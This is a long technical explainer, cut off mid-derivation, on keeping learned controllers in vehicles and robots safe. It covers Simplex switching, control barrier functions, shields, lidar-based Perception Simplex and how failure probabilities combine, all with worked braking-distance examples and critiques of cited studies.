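Suppose a vehicle is driving at v = 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the trusted controller can brake at b = 5 m/s². The vehicle's state is recoverable if the gap is at least its braking distance, v²/(2b), which is 10 m here.

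The monitor can't wait until the gap has shrunk to 10 m, because the untrusted controller might accelerate until the next check. In 0.1 seconds the vehicle would then cover

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

and reach 10.2 m/s. From that speed, it needs 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 m to stop. The trusted controller must therefore take over when the gap falls below about 11.4 m.

This rule uses only the vehicle's position and speed and assumes the worst possible command. If the monitor also checks the proposed command, it can intervene slightly later. For example, a command to hold the speed at 10 m/s is acceptable down to a gap of 11 m.

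On a slippery road that allows braking at only 2.5 m/s², the braking distance from 10.2 m/s doubles to 20.81 m, and the trusted controller must take over at about 21.8 m. A vehicle designed for the worst case would switch to the trusted controller at that distance on every road. If the road is known to be dry, the untrusted controller can keep driving for another 10.4 m, or about one second.

If the vehicle wrongly assumes a dry road, it switches at 11.4 m and then brakes at only 2.5 m/s². It hits the obstacle at

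√(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 11.4) ≈ 6.6 m/s

or 24 km/h. The monitor and the trusted controller have both worked as designed, but the value for the road's grip was wrong.

### What the proof assumes

The proof's conclusion holds only if all of its assumptions do:

- **The model of the physics is correct.** A mechanical fault can make a correct model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that Simplex may not function correctly after a physical failure, because the failure can change how the system behaves. They propose a modified architecture for handling software and physical failures together.
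- **Disturbances stay within the assumed limits.** The example assumes a stationary obstacle. If it could roll towards the vehicle at 1 m/s, the gap would shrink by about another 2 m before the vehicle stopped.
- **The measurements are true.** If the vehicle overestimates the gap by 3 m, it hands over 3 m too late.
- **The switch happens in time.** If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels about 3 m before it starts to slow down.
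- **The trusted controller works.** Sha adds that faults in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the trusted controller or the software that links the two. If all of them run on one computer, for instance, a crash of the untrusted program must not stop the others.

Engineers also have to find the set *R*. If it contains a state that is not recoverable, the proof fails. If it leaves out many recoverable states, the machine is safe but hands over to the trusted controller too early and loses availability. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that standard methods can produce a trusted controller and a switching rule if the physics and the safety limits are linear. No such direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles.

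### Checking a backup plan instead of a controller

Mehmood and colleagues have the machine always keep a verified plan, so it doesn't need a verified controller. At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and a second program adds a sequence of commands that should then bring the machine to safety. A car's plan might be to steer to the side of the road and stop. A monitor calculates where the plan could lead under every possible disturbance. It accepts the plan only if the machine would stay in admissible states throughout, even if it then repeated the last command forever.

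If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first command, which came from the untrusted controller. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, the machine continues with the plan stored earlier. The proof is again by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. The program that writes the plans can be a neural network, because the monitor checks every plan before using it.

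Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor could trivially ensure safety by rejecting every new plan. They therefore also prove that the untrusted controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the second program finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real programs will sometimes fail to meet these conditions, and the machine will then interrupt the untrusted controller unnecessarily.

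In one case study, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft that all had to cross the same circle. Without the monitor, two of the aircraft collided. With it, all 15 reached the other side while staying at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

This method moves much of the work from development to operation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) takes a similar approach for autonomous vehicles and computes the states a vehicle could reach within a short time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that such calculations may take too long for the small computers in many machines. To be safe, the calculations also have to overestimate the set of possible states, and the overestimate grows with each step, so the machine may hand over to the trusted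 controller earlier than necessary.

### Returning control to the AI component

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the trusted controller in the traditional Simplex architecture stays in charge permanently once it takes over. For the delivery vehicle, one false alarm would end its deliveries for the day. Their version returns control to the neural network after the danger has passed, and retrains the network during operation to make it safer. They applied it to a ground rover in a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas, among other systems.

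Returning control to the untrusted controller too early can make the machine switch rapidly between the two controllers. In the braking example, the trusted controller takes over at 11.4 m. If it gave control back at 11.5 m, the untrusted controller could cause another takeover at the next check. Engineers therefore usually require the machine to be well inside the recoverable region before the untrusted controller resumes.

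### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt. At a gap of 11.5 m the untrusted controller may accelerate freely, and at 11.3 m it has no influence. A control barrier function lets the system correct a command only as much as necessary.

Engineers define a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the states they want to stay in and negative in all others. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy the inequality

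dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall any further. The inequality implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so *h* never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. If a command violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

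In the braking example, *h* can be the gap that would remain after full braking, h = g − v²/(2b), where *g* is the current gap. If the vehicle accelerates at *u*, the gap shrinks at speed *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/b

Putting this into the inequality and solving for *u* gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

For a speed of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

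| Gap | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 24 m | 2 m/s² (the vehicle's maximum) |
| 20 m | 0 |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter begins to restrict the untrusted controller at 24 m and requires gradually harder braking as the gap closes. With γ = 10, it begins at 11.4 m, about where the Simplex monitor would switch, and reaches full braking within another 1.4 m. Developers can therefore set γ to make corrections early and gentle or late and abrupt.

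The inequality must hold at every moment, but a digital controller keeps applying each command until the next check. With γ = 10 and a gap of exactly 11.40 m, the filter would allow full acceleration. After 0.1 seconds, the gap would be 1.4 cm shorter than the vehicle's stopping distance. Engineers have to add a margin to cover this shortfall.

Finding a suitable function is the main difficulty. The gap alone would not work as *h* in this example, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only later. By the time the filter reacted, the brakes might be too weak to keep the gap safe. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing barrier functions for nonlinear systems with limited controls as an open problem. They also warn that several constraints can conflict and leave the filter with no permissible command. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can switch the correction on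 and off repeatedly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Engineers can also combine barriers with a Simplex switch, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses barriers to design the trusted controller.

Another way to avoid an abrupt switch is to take a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and give the trusted one more weight as danger increases. Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting commands can then cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command may steer straight into it.

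### Shields

A shield applies the same principle to a system with a finite number of states and actions, such as a robot that moves between squares on a warehouse floor. A program calculates in advance which actions are acceptable in each state. It starts with every state except the unsafe ones, then deletes any state in which every available action might lead to an unsafe or deleted state. It repeats this step until no more states need to be deleted. Each remaining state then has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, so the shield can block every action without that guarantee and the robot will still have a permitted action.

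Suppose a robot sometimes slides one square further than intended, and a corridor ends at a staircase. The shield blocks a move towards the stairs from two squares away, because the robot might slide over the edge. Everywhere else, the learned controller chooses freely. A shield can also protect the robot while it is still learning by trial and error.

The number of states limits this method. A TU Graz article about the computer scientist Bettina Könighofer describes a drone that learns to fly through a small, clearly defined course, where the control system still has to calculate billions of states. Ten variables with ten possible values each produce ten billion states, and a busy street needs far more variables.

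Researchers still consider shields and switches relevant to newer AI systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. When a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, either a shield or a switch intervenes.

### Safe regions for the current conditions

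Jäger and colleagues adapt the recoverable region to the machine's surroundings. Their small wheeled robot, designed for parcel delivery, must stay within 1 m of a planned path along the pavement. Whether the trusted controller can bring it back to the path depends on how sharply the path bends. A region that is safe for every possible bend is small, so the robot would often have to switch to the trusted controller early.

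The researchers therefore divide the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculate a separate region for each during development, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates which bends it will encounter before it could complete a recovery, and treats a state as recoverable only if the state lies in the regions for all of those bends. This gives the untrusted controller more room than a single region for all bends would, but it depends on a correct estimate. The robot can underestimate a sharp turn if it averages over a long stretch of the path, while noise in the data causes unnecessary takeovers if it uses a short one.

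The robot also has two trusted controllers. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The monitor allows an untrusted command if either controller could recover afterwards. During a recovery, the robot can start with the slower controller and switch to the faster one once it is close enough to the path.

To test the system, the researchers made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way. They first ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations they had used to calculate the regions. The monitor looked one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. On the real robot, looking one step ahead was not nearly enough. These are the combined results for three controller set-ups on three circular tracks:

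| How far the monitor looked ahead | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, the delay before the motors respond and limits on acceleration, so the real robot did not move as the proof assumed. A more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise suggested that looking 0.5 seconds ahead would be enough, but the real robot still broke the limit three times with that setting.

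Looking further ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier and leaves a margin for errors in the model. But the researchers found the 0.75 seconds by trial and error, and their proof doesn't cover it. If the takeovers were independent, 70 without a violation would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 4% per takeover, at 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues want to include slip and delays in the calculation so they can prove how much margin is necessary.

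They also tested a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The trusted controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. In all the real-world tests on circular tracks, the monitor's calculations took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available in each cycle.

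### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two physical systems to test Simplex with neural networks. In both, the trusted and untrusted software share one computer chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into virtual machines. The neural network runs in one virtual machine, while the trusted controller and the monitor run in the other, the only one that can control the motors. If the hypervisor works correctly, this design meets Sha's requirement that faults in the untrusted software must not corrupt the trusted part.

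The smaller system is a pole that a motor has to keep balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state *x* consists of four numbers, the angles of the pole and the arm and how fast each is changing. The researchers approximated the recoverable region by the states that satisfy

xᵀPx < 1

where *P* is a table of 16 numbers that they calculated in advance. The monitor evaluates this expression every 2 milliseconds. The trusted controller takes over when the value reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. When someone gave the pole a strong push, the trusted controller took over, steadied it and then let the network resume.

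The monitor checks only the current state, whereas the proof requires it to check the next one. One bad command could in principle move the pole from a recoverable state to one where the trusted controller can't save it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't predict the next state because computing time was limited and the real recoverable region is considerably larger than their approximation. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated recoveries from the edge of the approximated region, with the physical parameters varied by 5%, and found no failures, but they note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

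The neural network also came close to its time limit of 4 milliseconds, with the slowest of 10,000 measured responses arriving after 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor checks for late responses and can switch to the trusted controller when it detects one, so a delay should reduce availability rather than safety.

The larger system is a rover that drives along a corridor about 2 m wide. Writing equations for every situation would be difficult, so the researchers defined three safety zones around the rover based on distances from a laser scanner. If an obstacle enters the outer zone, the trusted controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s. In the middle zone, the limit is 1 m/s, and in the inner zone the rover stops until a person allows it to continue. The researchers chose these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving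 rover, the trusted controller ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

A simulated cyber-attack doubled the neural network's commands, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, but the trusted controller limited its speed near the walls, and it reached the end of the 20 m course without an emergency stop.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had kept the side zones small to avoid many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. They justify this by pointing out that the network can't command more than 1 m/s, which is slow enough to avoid a collision. But safety at the sides then depends on a limit in the untrusted component, and their attack removed that limit. They had validated only the front zones at the rover's full speed of 3 m/s.

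### The AI Safety Envelope

Fraunhofer's researchers surround the untrusted component with several protective measures, which together they call an envelope. The idea comes from *Towards integrating undependable self-adaptive systems in safety-critical environments* (Weiß, Schleiß and colleagues, 2018), where the untrusted component was the platform on which the AI would run. Self-driving cars need powerful computers, but the available platforms came from consumer electronics and lacked the necessary safety mechanisms. The researchers therefore proposed "self-adaptation envelopes" to manage such undependable parts within a dependable system. In a case study of autonomous driving, the envelopes handled potential failures of AUTOSAR Adaptive, a software platform for cars.

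For the Hitachi project with the simulated robot arm, Fraunhofer IKS developed this into the AI Safety Envelope, which protects against the AI's own errors. It combines self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures. The project summary doesn't define these terms or list the measures, but the names suggest that some shield the AI function from harmful inputs, others monitor its condition and others test its output.

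In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) worked through a list of general AI risk factors, analysed how each one affected the robot arm, and selected measures that could reduce the remaining risks during operation. They present this procedure as a new method for managing AI risks.

This differs from Simplex, where engineers start from the states the machine must avoid and don't need to know how the AI fails. The envelope's measures address known kinds of failure, so an unexpected kind might get past all of them. Neither the project summary nor the abstract by Kreutz and colleagues mentions a proof of safety, and the evidence they describe comes from simulation.

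In the 10,000 simulated scenarios, the complete envelope made the arm safer than any single measure did, which supports Fraunhofer's conclusion that the measures address different risks. Hitachi calls the improvement substantial, but without the missing rates, readers can't tell whether unsafe runs fell from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.01%. The summary also doesn't explain the statistical analyses behind its conclusion about lost productivity.

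Even a perfect result in these simulations would fall well short of showing that the system meets a typical safety target. If none of 10,000 independent scenarios were unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 3 in 10,000 per scenario. If a person entered the workspace ten times an hour, that bound would correspond to up to about three unsafe events per thousand hours of work.

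## What if the trusted part itself needs AI to see?

The braking proof assumes that the vehicle has measured the gap to the obstacle. If the delivery vehicle detects an obstacle 11.4 m ahead, the trusted controller can stop in time. If no sensor or program reports the obstacle, the monitor has no gap to check and lets the untrusted controller drive on. A monitor that relies on the learned pedestrian detector therefore repeats the detector's mistakes.

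*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with published investigation reports. In three, the car failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a roadside cushion) in its path. In the fourth, the Uber crash in Tempe, the software ignored the pedestrian as her classification changed. A trusted controller that used the same detections would not have braked either.

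### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers can often avoid this problem because they usually want AI for performance, not safety. In a car, AI can run adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings while a separate function prevents collisions. That function could use simple rules and either radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. To stay in its lane, the car could follow the signal from a cable in the road.

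Their preferred design adds AI to a system that already has an independent safety function, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the AI performs badly, a monitor returns control to the old controller. If that fails too, the safety function shuts the plant down. The AI's mistakes then cause unnecessary stops instead of accidents, and engineers only have to show that the new parts can't interfere with the safety function. Without an independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the system safe, as in Simplex. This works only if the system changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

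The argument is convincing for a reactor, where instruments can measure a dangerous temperature or pressure directly, but no instrument measures whether a person is standing in the road. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and give autonomous driving as an example. A cable is practical in a depot, but hardly in every street where a vehicle delivers parcels. Lidar with simple rules is more promising, but the rules have to distinguish obstacles from the road surface, and someone has to show which obstacles they might miss.

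### Finding obstacles without naming them

Bansal and colleagues took on this task, starting from the observation that a vehicle can avoid an obstacle without knowing whether it is a dog or a dustbin. Its path only has to stay outside the total area that obstacles occupy. The safety layer therefore needs only the distance to each obstacle and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. The vehicle loses time if the layer underestimates a distance but may crash if the layer overestimates it, so engineers need a strict limit on overestimation.

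Developers of other machines have made the same simplification. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) represents obstacles on a railway track as cubes 0.5 to 3 m wide, because learned classification is not yet ready for licensing. The construction forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) groups lidar points into objects, stops for any object in its path, and waits for an operator to tell it to continue.

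The lidar in Perception Simplex has 32 or 64 lasers stacked vertically, each at a fixed angle. On a flat road, a line between the points where two neighbouring beams hit the ground is level. If the next beam hits the back of a car, the line to that point rises steeply. An existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, counts a point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees.

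Geometry determines how tall an object must be for the algorithm to notice it at a given distance. The same group's *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derived this relationship and simplified it to a straight line:

y ≥ kx + b

Here *y* is the object's height, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect any object that satisfies the inequality. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network that detects pedestrians.

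The stopping-distance formula used earlier for the delivery vehicle converts the guaranteed detection range into a speed limit. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The guaranteed range behind this limit is only about 21 m, although the lidar can measure distances of up to 100 m. On snow that allows braking at 2 m/s², the limit would be 33 km/h. The assumed delay is too short, because the slowest measured calculations took 38 milliseconds to find obstacles and another 10 to check for missed ones. A delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the dry-road limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

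In normal operation, the learned software drives while the safety layer compares its own list of obstacles with the learned detector's. If the detector has missed an obstacle that the vehicle could hit before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

The researchers tested this in simulation with a stopped car 10 to 100 m ahead and initial speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. They deleted the stopped car from the learned detector's output. At speeds below the limit, the results matched those of a vehicle that braked fully from the start, so the system avoided every collision that braking could have prevented.

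They also checked the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, in which it had to find 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the algorithm's detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had found these too. In 153 cases the dataset's label was too large or misplaced, and in ten the algorithm had split a vehicle into several boxes. If all 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.04%. The evidence is weaker than that because many cases show the same object in successive frames.

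The comparison left out about 5,200 obstacles closer than 6.7 m, the distance at which the lowest beam reaches the ground. The algorithm needs a point on the ground in front of each obstacle, so detecting closer ones requires extra sensors mounted lower. For a delivery vehicle at walking pace, most of the important obstacles would be within this distance.

The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise, which could discard a real obstacle. It also assumes that every beam returns from the first solid surface it hits, which may not happen if the surface is extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.

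Fog causes a larger problem. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze shortens the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, the range would be 10 m, which would still allow a speed of 44 km/h on a dry road. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m, but the lidar is mounted 2.3 m above the ground. Its beams would no longer reach the road, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed.

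The safety layer also corrects only missed detections. If a deer jumps in front of the vehicle and the learned detector misses it, the safety layer brakes. It releases the brakes once the detector finds the deer, even if the vehicle then hits it. The researchers chose this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the safety layer can't judge which is worse. If the learned software detects a pedestrian but responds badly, Perception Simplex does not intervene.

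### Letting the two layers share information

Perception Simplex can greatly reduce availability. It has no lane information, so it may brake for an object beside the vehicle's route, and it can only brake to a halt. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) aims to solve both problems by letting the learned layer and the safety layer exchange information.

The safety layer verifies obstacles and sends their positions to the learned layer. If a planned action fails the safety check, the learned layer can plan again around these obstacles. The vehicle carries out the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise brakes. The proof resembles the one for Simplex and assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that the vehicle is always in a recoverable state.

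The learned layer, in turn, sends the lane boundaries to the safety layer. The safety layer brakes only for missed obstacles in the vehicle's own lane. It releases the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane and ignores those farther away. Safety engineers normally do not let a trusted part use unverified output like this, because errors in that output could spread to it.

Bansal and colleagues let the trusted part rely on AI only for information that neither affects the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They exclude, for example, the output of a processing stage that feeds the detector, because one error in that stage could make both layers miss the same obstacle. Lane detection qualifies in their design. If only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still has correct lanes and brakes when necessary, so their proof gives the same guarantee as for Perception Simplex.

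The difference appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle when no safety layer is present, and f₃ the probability that the lane error corrupts the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe action is then:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned layer alone
- f₁ for Perception Simplex
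- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, for example, these come to 55%, 10% and 28%. The researchers accept the increase from 10% to 28% because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They argue that if a car gets its lanes wrong, it could drift into oncoming traffic anyway.

That defence is only partly convincing. A lane boundary that is briefly half a metre off may do no harm by itself. But if the error places an undetected parked car outside the vehicle's lane, the safety layer may release the accelerator without braking, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

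The two errors may also occur together more often than independent errors would. In the experiments, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a low sun could cause errors in both. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns about such common causes when a learned sensor and its monitor use similar input data. It describes keeping AI out of monitors altogether as reasonable, since engineers need more confidence in a monitor than in the component it checks.

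The researchers tested the lane information in CARLA, in clear daylight without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs per situation:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
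|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With lane information | 0 | 0 | 7 |

No car hit the obstacle near the lane. The lane information therefore restored much of the lost availability, although the completed routes took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. The experiment could not show how much relying on this information reduced safety, because the researchers assumed throughout that the lanes were correct.

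The learned driver in CARLA could not accept obstacle positions from outside, so the researchers tested that link separately in nuPlan, another simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with a missed obstacle in its lane, because its planner often changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake. The researchers have not yet tested both links in one vehicle.

### Layers of imperfect AI

Fraunhofer's researchers accept AI in the protective layers as long as the last layer does not need it. Schneider and colleagues recommend this layering for both perception and risk models. The outer layers may combine neural networks with written rules, and ideally they work well enough that the last layer never has to act.

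Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York developed this approach in a three-year project called LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021), carmakers' pilot studies confirmed that passengers find autonomous vehicles slow and hesitant. The project aimed to let vehicles drive faster by assessing risks more accurately, including the risk that their perception is wrong.

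Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes an application in Hitachi's warehouses. A driverless vehicle uses the current work task and how people have moved at that spot before to estimate how likely a person is to step into its path, then decides whether to brake early. Project manager Rasmus Adler said the method worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in its driverless forklifts. The method still needed work for complex traffic. When the project ended in June 2024, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported that the partners had produced a reference safety architecture and contributed to several standards. None of these announcements gives a failure rate.

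The layers help against a missed pedestrian only if they don't all depend on the same perception. In the architecture that Schneider and colleagues propose, one perception component supplies both the normal driving software and the risk management. If it misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the input to both. The last layer therefore needs its own way of sensing obstacles, and if this has to work without AI, it has the same limits as the lidar in Perception Simplex.

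### Correcting what the AI reports

If no simpler sensor is available, engineers can keep the learned perception and design the system to assume the riskiest situation compatible with its output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, from September 2026, tests this on a simulated cruise control that follows a car and stays in its lane.

To learn which situations are compatible with each reading, the researchers drove for three hours in simulated weather and collected 5,000 pairs of perceived and true situations. They used the pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose internal numbers are probability distributions instead of fixed values. The network can produce a different output each time the program queries it about the same reading, and these outputs together form the set of possible situations.

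The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering programs into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with learned perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car in front. The correction kept it safe in 33 of those 45 (73%). These runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

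The other 12 failed because the true situation was sometimes outside the set, which breaks the condition the safety proof depends on. In separate test data, the set contained the true situation in 91.2% of cases. If the misses were independent, a run with 50 readings would have a 99% chance of at least one miss, so the proof probably did not apply to many of the successful runs either. The results also varied with the steering program, as the correction prevented all 15 failures with one program but only six of 15 with another.

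The method handles an inaccurate distance better than a missed person. If the detector reports an empty road, the riskiest possibility is that someone is standing directly ahead. A vehicle that acted on this would never move, so engineers would have to exclude that possibility, and to justify that they would need evidence that the detector rarely misses anyone.

### Which hazards simpler sensing covers

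Perception Simplex guarantees that the vehicle will stop for a stationary obstacle if the obstacle is tall enough, the air is clear and the vehicle keeps to its speed limit. This covers a parked truck or a person standing in the road beyond the lidar's minimum distance. It also covers obstacles moving away, since they leave more room to stop. It does not cover low debris or a vehicle that crosses the road from the side. It also doesn't cover stopping at red lights, because the lidar only detects obstacles.

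Simple sensing can still react to moving objects, though without a guarantee. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the corridor a vehicle will drive through and uses lidar to look for objects inside it. The system brakes if an object clearly blocks the corridor or a collision is imminent, and it can also combine weaker signs of both to decide whether to brake. The paper evaluates these decisions in random simulations in which the car in front brakes or another road user crosses the vehicle's path.

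A person about to step into the road is harder to handle. The lidar detects someone on the kerb only as an object outside the vehicle's path, like a lamp post. The vehicle could assume that every object might start walking towards it. At 30 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it takes 2.6 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.1 m. The vehicle would have to slow down for every lamp post, hedge and parked car within 4.1 m of its path, so on most streets it would always drive slowly.

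The vehicle has to recognise people to treat them differently from lamp posts. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reaches this conclusion for orchard robots. Lidar without classification may be enough to stop for a pedestrian in the robot's path, but not to give people larger safety zones or slow the robot near them.

Recognising people usually requires AI, but engineers can choose what happens when it makes a mistake. If the vehicle slows down for every object unless a neural network classifies it as a lamp post, the network can stop the vehicle from slowing down for a child by mistaking the child for a post. If the vehicle instead drives normally and slows down when the network recognises a person, it won't slow down early for a child the network misses, but the lidar can still trigger the brakes once the child is in the road.

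That may be too late. If the child steps out 5 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, the vehicle hits the child at 29 km/h. At 8 km/h, it would have stopped within 2 m.

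## What failure probability can be claimed for the whole system?

The delivery vehicle now has a learned detector, a monitor, a trusted controller and a lidar that can trigger the brakes. Its safety target of one serious injury in ten million hours of driving applies to all of them together, so somebody has to combine the evidence about each part into one figure for the vehicle.

The most direct way to measure the whole system's failure rate is to drive the complete vehicle and count its failures. As with the detector alone, showing a failure rate below λ with 95% confidence takes about 3/λ failure-free hours, which is 300 million hours for a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years. If one failure occurred in that time, the total would rise to about 4.7/λ hours, or 54 years for the fleet.

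The same rule applies to demands, which are occasions when a safety system has to act. After *n* demands without a failure, the bound on the probability of failure per demand is 3/n. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby considers such testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 tests.

### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Testing two parts separately would take far fewer tests than testing the whole system. Suppose a detector and its backup each fail on one demand in 1,000. About 3,000 failure-free tests of each would support those figures, and multiplying the two probabilities would give 10⁻⁶ for the whole system. Showing that figure directly would take three million tests of the whole system.

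As with the barriers in ReSonAte, multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities is correct only if the parts fail independently. Usually they don't, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose both parts fail only on the hardest 10% of demands, and each fails on 1% of those, independently of the other. Each part then fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ of all demands, so multiplying gives 10⁻⁶. But the two fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ of all demands, ten times as often.

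In general, let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that the parts fail on demand *x*, and p_A and p_B their averages over all demands. If the parts fail independently on any given demand, then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the demands that are hard for one part tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 9 × 10⁻⁶, nine times the product. It can also be negative. If a camera failed only in low sun and a lidar only in fog, they would fail together only if both conditions occurred at once. But engineers rarely know the covariance, and estimating it from joint failures takes about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

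Some safety cases multiply the parts' claimed failure probabilities anyway. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, describe one defence, which is that each part is much better than its claimed figure, so the product must be pessimistic. They object that nobody can tell whether this pessimism outweighs the dependence between the failures.

### A second part that may be perfect

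*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids the covariance by making a different kind of claim about the second part. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults, but it was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might believe it has no design faults at all.

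Littlewood and Rushby call a part perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. They leave random hardware faults out of the calculation. Let p_A be the probability that part A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p_B now be the probability that part B is imperfect. The derivation has three steps:

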